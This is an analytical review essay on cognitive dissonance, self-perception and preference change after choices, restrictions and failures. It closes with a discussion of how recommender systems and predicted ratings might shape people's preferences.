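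But even Festinger's version of the theory implies that choice should have made some difference, because being told to do something, like being paid $20 to do it, helps to justify doing it. His defenders could say that a sentence from an experimenter is a weak reason compared with money. It would then be hard to explain why such a sentence appeared to matter so much in the older experiments, unless many of those results were exaggerated.

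The students' discomfort seems to be weaker evidence against self-perception than Vaidis and colleagues think. Bem didn't deny that people feel uncomfortable. He claimed that discomfort isn't needed to explain the change, and in these data it didn't explain it. His theory has other difficulties. Bem, like Festinger, would expect choice to matter. He also expected people to rely on their behavior when their inner cues are weak, but students who rate a tuition increase 1.6 out of 9 seem to have a clear opinion of it.

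A third possibility is self-persuasion, in which people change their minds because of the arguments they come up with. A student who has to defend higher fees might think of smaller classes or longer library hours and find these reasons convincing. This was Janis and King's explanation, and it fits the replication well, because high-choice and low-choice students had the same task and so should have persuaded themselves equally. It also fits the link between discomfort and attitude. Students who easily thought of good arguments probably felt less conflicted, and Vaidis and colleagues cite evidence that people persuade themselves more when arguments come easily.

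Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out self-persuasion, but suggest that dissonance has an advantage because it also explains the students' discomfort. That discomfort may have a simpler source, since the students believed that a committee would use their arguments in deciding whether to raise their fees. This is a good reason to feel uneasy, whether or not the unease changes anyone's mind.

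Students who wrote the neutral essay did not contradict themselves, but they also did not spend five minutes thinking about the benefits of higher tuition, and they were under less pressure to sound consistent when they gave their opinion on the questionnaire a moment later. Comparing them with the other essay writers therefore can't show whether contradicting oneself changed attitudes. A better comparison would be a group that lists the arguments a supporter of the increase might give, without arguing for it. If that group's attitudes moved as far as those of the students who argued for the increase, contradicting oneself would have added nothing.

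Self-persuasion seems to me the simplest explanation of the replication, though nobody has tested it directly against the others with groups of this size. If it is correct, the students changed their attitudes because they thought of reasons they hadn't considered before, not to fit what they had done. They might have changed about as much if they had read the same reasons in someone else's essay. The existing data allow a first check, since three raters scored how persuasive each essay was. Students who wrote more persuasive essays should have changed their attitudes more, although that would again be only a correlation.

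## Do people come to value what they cannot change?

The students in the 39 laboratories changed their attitudes about as much when they were told to write as when they chose to, but all of them had written something they disagreed with. A tenant whose rent goes up or a voter whose candidate loses hasn't said or done anything that conflicts with their opinions.

Classic dissonance theory gives little reason to expect a tenant to come to approve of a rent increase, since the tenant didn't choose it and isn't responsible for it. In Brehm's experiment, people who received an item as a gift also showed no sign of liking it more just because they owned it. If people do come to approve of what others impose on them, they probably aren't doing it to justify their own behavior.

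Festinger's theory predicts that people adjust their opinions more after a free choice they can't undo, such as a final sale, than after something imposed on them, such as a confiscation. Someone who buys a car and can't return it has one less way to reduce dissonance, so he should be more likely to change his opinion of the car.

People can come to think better of what they have, which psychologists call "sweet lemons", or worse of what they can't get, which is called "sour grapes". A man who can't afford a house may come to enjoy his rented flat without thinking any worse of houses, so evidence for one kind of adjustment is not evidence for the other.

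### Forbidden toys

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, put 22 children, aged about four, in a position rather like the fox's. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between pairs. The experimenter then told the child not to play with the second-ranked toy and left the room for ten minutes, watching through a one-way mirror. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and none played with the forbidden toy. Some weeks later, 11 children took part again. This time the experimenter made no threat but took the toy with him when he left. The table shows how the toy's rank changed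 when the children ranked the toys again.

| | Liked it more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (same 22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy removed, no threat (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The severe threat gave children enough reason to leave the toy alone. The mild threat gave them little reason, and eight children seem to have justified leaving the toy alone by deciding that it wasn't so good. Festinger would have expected this. Bem could explain it too, since a child who sees that he left a toy alone just to avoid annoying someone might infer that he didn't much want it.

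The children whose toy had been taken out of the room were in the situation most like the fox's, and none of them came to like the toy less. Aronson and Carlsmith thought that liking had increased because the experimenter had drawn attention to the toy by singling it out, or because the children had grown tired of the other four. Inconsistent answers can't explain the increase, because a toy in second place can rise by one place but fall by three, so random changes should lower its average rank.

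The same experimenter issued the threats and asked for the second ranking, and he had spent weeks getting to know the children, so he could have influenced their answers without meaning to. The children also got to play with the forbidden toy before ranking it again, so they had gone without it for only ten minutes. Aronson and Carlsmith's results are good evidence that being briefly deprived of something doesn't by itself make children dislike it, but they don't show what happens when the loss is permanent.

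### No returns

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, compared free choices that people could undo with ones they couldn't. They taught Harvard students to take and develop photographs. Each student made two prints and chose one to give the experimenter, supposedly for the project's files in England. The experimenter told some students that the print would be sent off at once, and told others that they could swap it for the other one during the next few days. The experimenter phoned the second group before the deadline to ask if they wanted to swap.

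The students had rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a 17-point scale. When they rated the prints again about three days later, the preference for the print they had kept had grown by a little over a point among the 13 students who couldn't swap and shrunk by between one and two points among the 12 who could (p = 0.03). Gilbert and Ebert left out the one student who had asked to swap. About a week later, after the deadline had passed, the difference between the groups was much the same, though not quite significant when measured from the first ratings (p = 0.06).

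Students who knew the choice was final may have chosen more carefully and so ended up with a print they liked better. Gilbert and Ebert's next experiment avoided this problem by telling students whether the choice was final only after they had made it. Students ranked nine art posters and picked either their third or their fourth to take home. The experimenter then told some that they could exchange it at any time in the next month and others that the choice was final. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher on average than before. The 15 who could exchange theirs ranked it almost exactly where they had the first time.

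Students were randomly assigned to be able to exchange their poster or not after everyone had chosen, so the selection artifact should be about the same size in both groups. It might not be identical, because 12 of the 29 students took the poster they had ranked fourth, and they had probably liked it better all along. Gilbert and Ebert report that the results followed the same pattern without these students. The main weakness is the small sample. The difference is about d = 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.5.

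Gilbert and Ebert think that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of mental habits that make a disappointing outcome feel better, and that it starts working only once they can't change the outcome. They also describe a simpler process, in which a buyer who can still return a small sports car keeps asking himself whether it is too cramped, while a buyer who can't return it has no reason to keep looking for faults. If so, a final sale ends the search for faults rather than giving the buyer a new motive to like the car.

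They concede that dissonance theory could also explain the opposite result. People who could have exchanged a poster but kept it had in effect chosen it twice, which might have made them like it more.

When other students predicted their own reactions, they did not expect the option to exchange a print or poster to affect how much they liked it. In a third study, most people said they would rather be in the version of the poster experiment that allowed exchanges. Students in that version had grown no fonder of their posters. But the preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a month to change your mind is useful if you picked the wrong poster.

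### Warming to the likely winner

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied outcomes that, unlike the students' posters, people had not chosen and that had not happened yet. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave a short survey to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It began with one of five versions of a forecast attributed to a group of expert analysts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

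The more likely a Bush presidency seemed, the better Republicans thought of it, and the same was true of a Gore presidency. Democrats showed the same pattern for Gore and a weaker one for Bush that was not quite statistically significant. People with no party allegiance showed neither pattern. Republicans who expected Bush to lose therefore thought less of a Bush presidency (sour grapes) and more of a Gore presidency (sweet lemons) than Republicans who expected Bush to win.

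Surveys had found similar shifts after earlier elections. Voters liked Ronald Reagan more and Jimmy Carter less once Reagan had won in 1980, but by then they had also seen how the two men behaved in victory and defeat. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes before anyone had won. They acknowledge, however, that a forecast also tells people how others will vote, and that people may move toward the majority.

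Their second study therefore used a decision that wasn't up for a vote. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change over the next three years at 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. When a very large change was described as more likely, students rated a decrease as more desirable and an increase as less undesirable. Likelihood didn't affect their ratings of very small changes.

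Each student gave only one rating, and nobody chose anything, so neither the selection artifact nor noise in repeated ratings can explain this result. A student who reads that the university will probably raise tuition sharply might assume that it has a pressing reason, and so find the increase more acceptable. It is harder to see why she would also think better of a large tuition cut when it was likely, though she might suspect that an unlikely cut would be reckless.

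Kay and colleagues explain the results with system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the arrangements they live under as legitimate, even if they had no part in making them and are worse off because of them. They add that people do this only for outcomes that matter to them, which might explain why earlier research was inconsistent. In 1982, Tom Pyszczynski found that people rated a lottery prize as more attractive when they thought they had a better chance of winning it, but only if the prize was large. William and Claire McGuire found no such adjustment in 1991, when they asked students about events such as a rise in ticket prices for major sports.

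### When a ban makes people want something more

Jack Brehm, who ran the experiment with toasters and lamps, proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom are motivated to get it back and so value it more. He called this reactance. In an experiment that he and three colleagues published the same year, participants showed the opposite of sour grapes, rating a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

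Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that people can react in either way, depending on how certain the restriction is. If a restriction is sure to take effect, Kristin Laurin told Medical Xpress (2011), "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall". If it might be defeated, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates a person to fight it. According to Laurin and colleagues, most dissonance experiments concerned things that had already happened, whereas most reactance experiments left people a way around the restriction. Brehm's participants, for example, could have bought the record in a shop.

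In the first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told that the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably (p = 0.04), and students told that it was only probable viewed them less favorably (p = 0.06). Both differences came from the students who drove often.

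Laurin and colleagues saw that information could explain this. A law that is certain to pass has presumably met little opposition, which suggests that it is a good idea. Their second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using cell phones while driving. Half the participants read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India. Both versions gave the same information about whether such bans were sensible, but only the American ban affected the participants. Compared with participants who read about the Indian ban, those who read about the American ban said phoning while driving mattered less to them when the ban was certain and more when it was merely likely.

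The Indian comparison is a clever control, but it doesn't remove every kind of information. A ban that is certain to pass in the United States is evidence of what other Americans approve of, and Americans may care more about that than about what Indians approve of.

Some of the article's p-values also look too low. For several comparisons between two groups, it reports tests with three degrees of freedom, the number for comparing four groups. With the correct number, one, the same test values would give a p of about 0.06 instead of 0.02 for the certain American ban compared with no ban, and about 0.10 instead of 0.04 for the very likely ban. The differences between the American and Indian versions would still be significant.

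Laurin's reasoning seems to imply that people should react less strongly as their chance of winning shrinks. In the phone experiment, some people read that officials had a reasonable chance of voting against the ban, and others read that the chance was quite small. The two groups reacted about equally, and the effect reversed only when the ban was certain. Perhaps people treat any chance as worth fighting for, or perhaps the experiment, with only about 32 people in each group, was too small to detect a gradual decline.

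The tuition study is harder to reconcile with this account. Students resented a very large increase less when it had an 80% chance than when it had a 20% chance, even though it might still not happen, much like a speed limit that officials will probably approve. One difference is that people could still lobby the officials, who had yet to vote, while the trustees had made a forecast, which students could hardly influence. People's reactions may therefore depend on whether they think they can influence the outcome, and certainty is just the clearest sign that they can't. Researchers could test this by keeping the probability of a restriction the same and varying whether people can appeal against it.

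Laurin and colleagues expect their rule to have limits. If the American government announced that it would arrange all marriages, people would probably not come to accept the policy, however certain it was. They also suggest that how certain a restriction seems matters more than how certain it is. They apply this to the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, when people who had seen neighboring regimes fall might have stopped regarding their own as permanent. This is speculation, but it illustrates why the difference between acceptance and reactance would matter outside the laboratory.

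### The day a ban begins

Laurin later tested whether people adjust when an expected change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization*, published in 2018, reports three field studies, one of them preregistered. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the days after it began than in the days just before. Ontarians did the same with a new smoking ban.

In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after his first inauguration, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The shift seemed to depend on how real the presidency had come to feel, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon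 as They Take Effect*.

Researchers can't randomly assign a president, so they have to check other explanations one at a time. Habituation, the fading of a reaction as people get used to something, can't easily explain a change within three days. Noise in the ratings should move about as many people down as up if they use the scale the same way each time. Selecting people who disliked Trump beforehand would produce a false rise through regression to the mean. But Laurin also found the shift among people who thought he had performed badly at his inauguration. They gave that opinion afterward, so selecting them should, if anything, have hidden a rise.

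New information is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shift. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing recently that changed their opinion. But people don't always know what has changed their opinion. Someone who had feared chaos on the first day and saw none had learned something, even if she wouldn't have called it news, and so had a San Franciscan who got through a few days without buying bottled water.

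Social norms are another possible explanation, since people can learn from a law what their neighbors approve of. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes earlier research on same-sex marriage in the United States and Europe. Attitudes toward gay people were already improving before legalization, and they improved much faster afterward. Most people lost nothing when same-sex couples could marry, so they had no restriction to accept. A law can therefore probably change attitudes without the process Laurin describes. Norms explain the Trump result less well, because people learned nothing new on inauguration day about how other Americans had voted. Some people may, however, have felt that they ought to speak more respectfully of a president than of a president-elect.

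People may support existing rules partly because they treat the rules as information, as a survey about drugs suggests. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) asked 5,053 people about real drugs and about hypothetical ones with corresponding properties. Support for legality was about 39 points higher for the median legal drug than for its hypothetical counterpart, and about 13 points lower for illegal drugs than for theirs. When they gave randomly chosen participants information about harm, the gap for legal drugs narrowed by about 18 points, nearly half. Many people had apparently taken a drug's legality as a sign that it was fairly safe, which is a reasonable inference if you know little else about it. The rest of the gap could reflect familiarity, or a liking for existing rules as such. The survey doesn't show that the laws caused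 these opinions, because voters' opinions also influence the laws.

### Sour grapes after a failed test

Most of these studies concern sweet lemons, the tendency to like what one is stuck with. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent looked for sour grapes, the tendency to devalue what one can't get, in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. Their article, *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020), reports that people who failed at first expected less happiness from succeeding later.

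Sjåstad explains the procedure in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*. Participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received false feedback. The experimenters told a random half that they had scored in the bottom 20% and the other half that they had scored in the top 20%. Participants then predicted how happy they would be, from 0 to 10, if they came in the top 10% on the real test. Those who believed they had done badly predicted less happiness and were more inclined to say that the test had little to do with who they were or how successful they would be in life. The experimenters then told everyone they had achieved a top score, and the two groups were equally happy.

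This evidence is stronger than that from most of the older experiments because the samples were larger, the feedback was random, and two of the six experiments were preregistered replications. The effect appeared for pride and gratitude as well as happiness. The main exception was people strongly motivated to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

There is another possible explanation for this finding. Someone who scores near the bottom in practice and then near the top in the real test has good reason to doubt that the test measures anything, so he might expect to care less about his score even if he isn't protecting his pride. Sjåstad takes the participants' happiness with their final score as evidence that they had cared about it all along. But they had also just had a pleasant surprise, which the other group hadn't, and this may have made up for caring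 less. Under either explanation, they were wrong about how they would feel.

The participants also differ from those in the other studies because nobody had told them they couldn't succeed. A poor practice score only made a top result unlikely, and by Laurin's reasoning an obstacle that might be overcome should have made them want it more. Perhaps it matters that they had already failed. A new speed limit doesn't reflect on a driver's abilities, so he can fight it without risking his opinion of himself. This experiment is the closest of them to Aesop's story, because the fox also tried and failed.

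### Conscripts and fraternity pledges

If unpleasant experiences lead people to approve of them, the effect should be visible in armies and fraternities, which put many people through such experiences. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on studies comparing people who had to serve in the military with people who did not, and on studies following fraternity members over time. It concludes that coerced or effortful participation did not produce the approval that induced-compliance research implies, under either democratic or authoritarian governments. In fraternities, hazing did not predict greater solidarity.

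Dissonance theory makes different predictions for fraternity members and conscripts. A student who joins a fraternity volunteers, puts up with the hazing and could leave. Like the people in Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment, he has a lot to justify, so the theory implies that he should value the fraternity more. The finding on hazing therefore counts against the theory. A conscript is in the army because the law requires it, which is ample justification, so Festinger would not have expected him to approve of military service. If conscripts don't come to approve of it, that is evidence against the idea that people come to like whatever is imposed on them, but that idea is closer to system justification than to dissonance.

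Hazing is common, and writers often use dissonance to explain why. In a survey of more than 700 people who practice Brazilian jujitsu, reported in the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, 53% said that promotion to a new belt involved running a gauntlet while training partners whipped them with untied belts. The popularity of such customs doesn't show that they make anyone more loyal, since members may keep them up because they enjoy them or because they had to go through them themselves. The findings on fraternities may also not apply elsewhere. Cimino and Thomas (2026) note that research on hazing covers groups as different as college fraternities and war cults, and that some of it is about individuals and some about whole groups.

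Field studies of this kind measure the total effect of an experience. A conscript learns what the food, officers and boredom are like, and may well think less of the army as a result. If he also adjusts to being stuck there, that adjustment would have to outweigh what he has learned to show up as approval. Gilbert and Ebert avoided this problem by giving both groups the same posters and varying only whether they could exchange them. An equivalent study of conscription would compare recruits who do the same service but differ in whether they can apply to leave.

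## Do the changes last and affect real decisions?

Most experiments on choice end within an hour and measure preferences with a rating scale. A student who raises her rating of a toaster from 6 to 7 after choosing it may like it more, but she may also be using the scale differently or want the experimenter to think she chose well. If she does like it more, she should still like it more a month later, be willing to pay more for it, choose it again when the choice has consequences, and give it the same rating when nobody can compare that rating with her earlier one.

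### Ratings three years later

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, had students rate 80 vacation destinations three times: before choosing between pairs of them, a few minutes afterwards, and about three years later. Nineteen students made these hypothetical choices themselves, and a computer picked at random for another 20. When two destinations had started with equal ratings, students who chose for themselves rated the chosen one higher both minutes and years later. Their ratings of the rejected one did not change reliably, and the computer's picks had no effect.

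A lasting change in ratings doesn't by itself show that choosing caused it, because the selection artifact lasts too. If a student's first rating of Greece was too low, she will probably rate it higher three years later whether or not she chose it. Sharot and colleagues therefore asked the control group to choose for themselves after all the ratings. The destinations they picked had already risen in the ratings they gave on the first day. This rise, which is the artifact, was smaller than the rise among students who had chosen on the first day (p < 0.025).

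This comparison probably makes the effect of choosing look too large. Tastes change over three years, so a choice at the end is a weaker guide to what a student liked at the start, and the control group's artifact will be too small. For the late ratings, the bias makes the effect look too small, because the control group chose only about six months after giving them. A direct comparison of the late ratings would have been better evidence, but the article reports only that the overall pattern did not differ reliably between the early and late ratings. By the time of the late ratings, nine people remained in each group, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

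Older studies of much shorter periods had conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which the spread in ratings of books stayed constant for half an hour. In another, on jobs, people showed no change at first, regret after four minutes, the usual spread after 15 minutes and no spread after 90. The artifact should be about equally large at every delay, so it can't explain these changes, but chance can.

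Experience can also undo the effect. Victor Vroom and Edward Deci followed business school graduates into their first jobs. During the first year, the graduates came to think less of the employer they had chosen, and their opinion stayed low for the next two and a half years. They had found out what the job was like, whereas Sharot's students rated places they had only imagined visiting for the study. According to Sharot and colleagues, the graduates also kept their lowered opinion of the employers they had turned down. They had little chance to test that opinion.

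### Paying before smelling

Coppin and colleagues also ran three experiments with odors. In the first two, after people chose between similar odors, their ratings of those odors spread apart and stayed apart for a week, but neither experiment had a control for the artifact. In the third, the researchers gave each of 23 people a dozen five-franc coins and presented 20 odors one at a time. Before smelling each odor, participants decided whether to pay a coin for it, and they had to pay for exactly ten. This avoided the artifact because nobody knew which odor was coming, so the decisions couldn't reveal anyone's taste.

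People's ratings of unpleasant odors changed more favorably when they had paid for the odors than when they had smelled them for free, on the same day (p = 0.011) and a week later (p = 0.017). This is better evidence of a lasting change than the three-year study provides, because the artifact can't have produced it. But the experiment was small, and the researchers tested only the unpleasant odors because they expected dissonance only when people had paid for something bad. The article is also inconsistent about whether the effect changed over the week, since the text reports no significant change but the test beside it has a p-value below 0.001. Paying for an odor also isn't the same as choosing it over another, so the experiment is closer to Aronson and Mills's study, in which people valued a group more after a severe initiation.

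### Choosing between lotteries

Economists usually judge preferences by what people choose when something is at stake. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic give several reasons to distrust hypothetical ratings. Nothing depends on the answer, so people have little reason to think hard about it. The options are often vague, and a participant who sees only the word "Greece" may imagine a different vacation each time. Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people would choose.

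Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lotteries with real prizes. One choice was between a 32% chance of £4.70 (otherwise £1.50) and a 38% chance of £3.70 (otherwise £1.70). The first pays slightly more on average and the second is less risky, so the choice depends on taste. Earlier, each participant had chosen between the first lottery and a plainly worse or better one, such as the same lottery with a top prize of £4.50 or £4.90. The researchers randomly assigned the worse or better alternative, so they could control whether people took or rejected the first lottery without deceiving them. Everyone made eight choices of each kind, and the computer paid out one of the 16.

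The main analysis covered the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery. On average, those who had earlier taken the target lotteries chose them 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for those who had not seen them before. The article's significance test implies that the earlier choice had an effect of about d = 0.03 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.13 to 0.19). This interval excludes the average of 0.26 that Izuma and Murayama found for ratings, though choices and ratings are not strictly comparable. Half of the pairs left little room for change, because people picked the target lottery at least 86% of the time whatever they had done before. In the other half, people who had taken it earlier picked it about two percentage points more often, which could easily be chance.

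The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that choosing something, for whatever reason, makes people want it more. It is weaker evidence against the main theories. Someone who turns down a chance of £4.50 for the same chance of £4.70 gives up nothing, so Festinger would expect no dissonance. An observer would learn only that she likes money, so Bem would expect no change either. She also hardly needs to deliberate, so an account based on deliberation would predict little change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices involving a tradeoff need a separate test. Their result is harder to reconcile with the blind-choice experiment by Sharot and colleagues, whose participants also gave up nothing they could see. But those participants believed that the choice reflected their own taste, and they were choosing vacations, which are easier to reimagine than a 32% chance of £4.70.

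### What people will pay

Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, tested choices between things people wanted about equally. Participants, who had not eaten for four hours, got 4 Australian dollars and bid on snacks. They knew that the computer would later draw a random price for one of the snacks. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they bought the snack at that price, and otherwise they kept the money. The best bid was therefore what the snack was worth to them. Someone who valued it at $2 but bid $3 might have to pay $2.80, and if she bid $1 she might miss buying it for $1.20.

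Participants bid on every snack, chose between snacks they had valued about equally, and bid again. As a control, they made half of the choices only after the second round of bidding. Some snacks were never for sale, so bids on them were hypothetical, and a separate group rated how much they liked the snacks instead of bidding. The table gives the spread for hard choices, calculated from the average changes in the article, and the correlation between the first and second valuations.

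| | Spread, standard order | Spread, control order | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, snacks for sale | $0.40 | $0.01 | $0.39 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 1, snacks not for sale | $0.39 | $0.01 | $0.38 | 0.80 |
| Experiment 2, snacks for sale | $0.33 | $0.19 | $0.14 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2, snacks not for sale | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.08 | 0.53 |
| Experiment 1, liking from 1 to 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

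Choosing widened the gap between bids on snacks for sale by 39 cents in the first experiment and 14 cents in the second, when the average bid was a little under $2. Both effects were statistically significant, which is good evidence that choosing can change what people will pay, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

Voigt and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the effect is robust only when people can actually get the snack. In the first experiment, the same people bid on snacks that were for sale and snacks that weren't, and the effect was equally large for both. In the second, each person saw only one kind. The effect was 14 cents for snacks that were for sale and 8 cents for those that weren't, and even the smaller effect was significant (p = 0.04). The difference between the two could easily be chance (p of about 0.2, calculated from the article's tests).

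They also found no effect on ratings of liking, here or in a third experiment with 35 people. But in the first experiment, people's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.13, compared with about 0.9 in Brehm's study. Ratings that unreliable were unlikely to reveal a small effect, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing changes what people bid but not how much they like things.

Participants knew that the snack in the auction would be one they had chosen, so their second bids on rejected snacks probably no longer mattered. Some may have bid low on those snacks for that reason, but this can't explain why participants bid more for the snacks they had chosen.

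### Choices people have forgotten

People's preferences may change after a choice even when they don't remember what they chose, although they would seem to need that knowledge to justify the choice or infer their preferences from it. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) suggested this in people with amnesia. It also found as much change in people with normal memory who were kept busy with another task, and the researchers concluded that the change can be fairly automatic. In the second odor experiment by Coppin and colleagues, ratings also spread apart after choices that people had forgotten.

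The artifact critique undermines both results because, as Izuma and Murayama point out, the artifact doesn't depend on remembering a choice either. Two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (memory for particular past experiences), used the control order and, according to Voigt and colleagues, found an effect of choosing only when people remembered the choice. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) agree in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*. The Institut du Cerveau, the Paris institute where several of the researchers work, likewise says in a summary that past choices alter our preferences only when we remember them.

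But subtracting the artifact doesn't make remembered and forgotten choices comparable. People may remember the choices they cared about most. The memory test can also misclassify choices if it comes after the second rating, as it did in the odor experiments. Someone who has forgotten her choice may guess that she took whichever odor she likes better now. If her liking moved toward the chosen odor, she will guess right and the researchers will count the choice as remembered. In the second odor experiment, people identified their choices correctly about 60% of the time. If those who had forgotten guessed right half the time, only about 20% of the choices were actually remembered, and two-thirds of the correct answers were guesses.

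*Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* reports that people who misremembered their first choice between two paintings were much more likely to reverse it later. This result is equally hard to interpret. They may have forgotten their first choice and so felt no need to be consistent with it, or they may have changed their minds and assumed that they had always preferred the other painting, much as Bem and McConnell's students misremembered their old opinions.

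The coin experiment is the best evidence that people don't need to remember what they did for it to change their preferences. Participants were right only 49% of the time about which odors they had paid for, no better than guessing, yet they rated unpleasant odors more favorably if they had paid for them. But they knew about the payment when they smelled the odor. They could have justified the expense then, or inferred that the smell couldn't be so bad, and kept the improved impression after forgetting the coin. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both require people to be aware at some point of what they did, but not necessarily when they give their last rating.

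This may also explain how an effect could last three years, even though students could hardly have remembered a long series of imaginary choices. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people may have remembered their previous rating instead. Researchers could test this by having some participants skip the rating right after the choice.

### Changed signals in the brain

Brain imaging can measure how much people value something without relying on their ratings. Sharot's group in 2009 and Izuma's in 2010 both found that, after a choice, activity in the striatum changed in the same direction as the ratings, though only Izuma's group controlled for the artifact.

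A changed signal suggests that the options' value to the person changed, but doesn't show why. A person's response to Greece should be stronger whether they relieved a conflict, inferred that they like Greece, or thought of new reasons to go there. Other researchers have looked for signs of conflict, and found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula during a choice predicted how preferences would change. But these regions respond to many things besides discomfort, including the difficulty of a decision. Voigt and colleagues also note that the findings still need to be confirmed with a control for the artifact.

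### Trying to look consistent

People may also say they like what they chose so that the experimenter won't think them fickle. This is called impression management, and it would change what people say without changing what they like. If it explains the effect, the effect should disappear when people can't look inconsistent or when they have nothing to gain by looking consistent.

The older evidence is mixed. The findings that Altay and Mercier cited on private acts and automatic reactions support the objection, while Harmon-Jones's experiment with the discarded note counts against it. Festinger and Carlsmith and, later, Rosenberg all had someone seemingly unconnected to the experiment measure attitudes, but Rosenberg got the opposite result. This precaution works only if students believe that the person is unconnected.

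The coin experiment is harder to explain as impression management. People who don't know which odors they paid for can't adjust their ratings to match, and they still rated those odors more favorably a week later. The change in the striatum that remained after controlling for the artifact also counts against this explanation, since people can't easily fake it.

Participants in the auction bid with money, but the penalty for a slightly dishonest bid is too small to rule out polite answers. If a participant bids 20 cents more than a snack is worth to her, and the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $4, there is a 5% chance that the price falls in the extra 20 cents, in which case she overpays by 10 cents on average. Her expected loss is half a cent, and only if the computer picks that snack. A participant who wanted to look decisive could easily afford that. A better test would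 have people choose between products in the laboratory and then, weeks later, sell them the same products in what appears to be an ordinary shop.

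## What the findings imply for choices arranged by AI systems

Picking one of five films listed by a streaming service resembles free choice in the experiments. Writing with an assistant that finishes a student's sentences, mostly in favor of one side of a debate, resembles induced compliance, and being refused a loan by a bank's software resembles constraint. The experiments therefore give some idea of what to expect, but each situation differs from the laboratory in ways that could change the result.

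### Picking from a short list

Brehm used his students' ratings to decide which two articles to offer them, and a recommender system does something similar when it predicts what a user will like and displays those items. Once the artifact is removed, choosing seems to widen the gap between chosen and rejected options by a d of about 0.4 or less. The list itself should have a smaller effect, because it changes only some people's choices. Suppose that listing a film raises the share of viewers who pick it from 20% to 50%, and that picking a film raises a viewer's liking for it by 0.3 standard deviations. Average liking then rises by 0.30 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. (These numbers are invented.)

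A good recommender lists films the viewer likes about equally, and close choices should change preferences most. If one film is clearly the best, picking it should change little, as with Alós-Ferrer and Granic's lotteries. If the software starts a film and the viewer lets it play, she is more like the people in Sharot's control groups, who confirmed a computer's pick and did not reliably change their ratings. Being able to give up on a film after five minutes may also keep viewers from growing fonder of it, since Gilbert and Ebert's students grew no fonder of posters they could exchange.

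The viewer never rejected the films that the service left off the list, so she has no reason to justify doing without them. Even in Lee's experiment, where three snacks were on display, ratings of the worst one did not fall. Self-perception could have a wider effect, because a viewer who picks one of five thrillers may conclude that she likes thrillers, even though the list contained nothing else. She would be overlooking how the list limited her choice, much as the $1 students overlooked how hard it was to refuse.

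### Predicted ratings

Some services also display a predicted rating beside each item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of these predictions in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In two of them, people rated television programs immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved toward the system's prediction. The shift increased linearly with how far the researchers had distorted the prediction. This is called anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen.

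Persuasion can explain the result, but the selection artifact can't easily do so, because the researchers, not the viewers, determined the distortion. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it was not purely numerical. A viewer who isn't sure how much she liked a comedy may sensibly treat a good system's prediction as evidence. Her rating would then change even if her enjoyment didn't. Recording whether she watches a second episode would test her preference better than asking for a rating.

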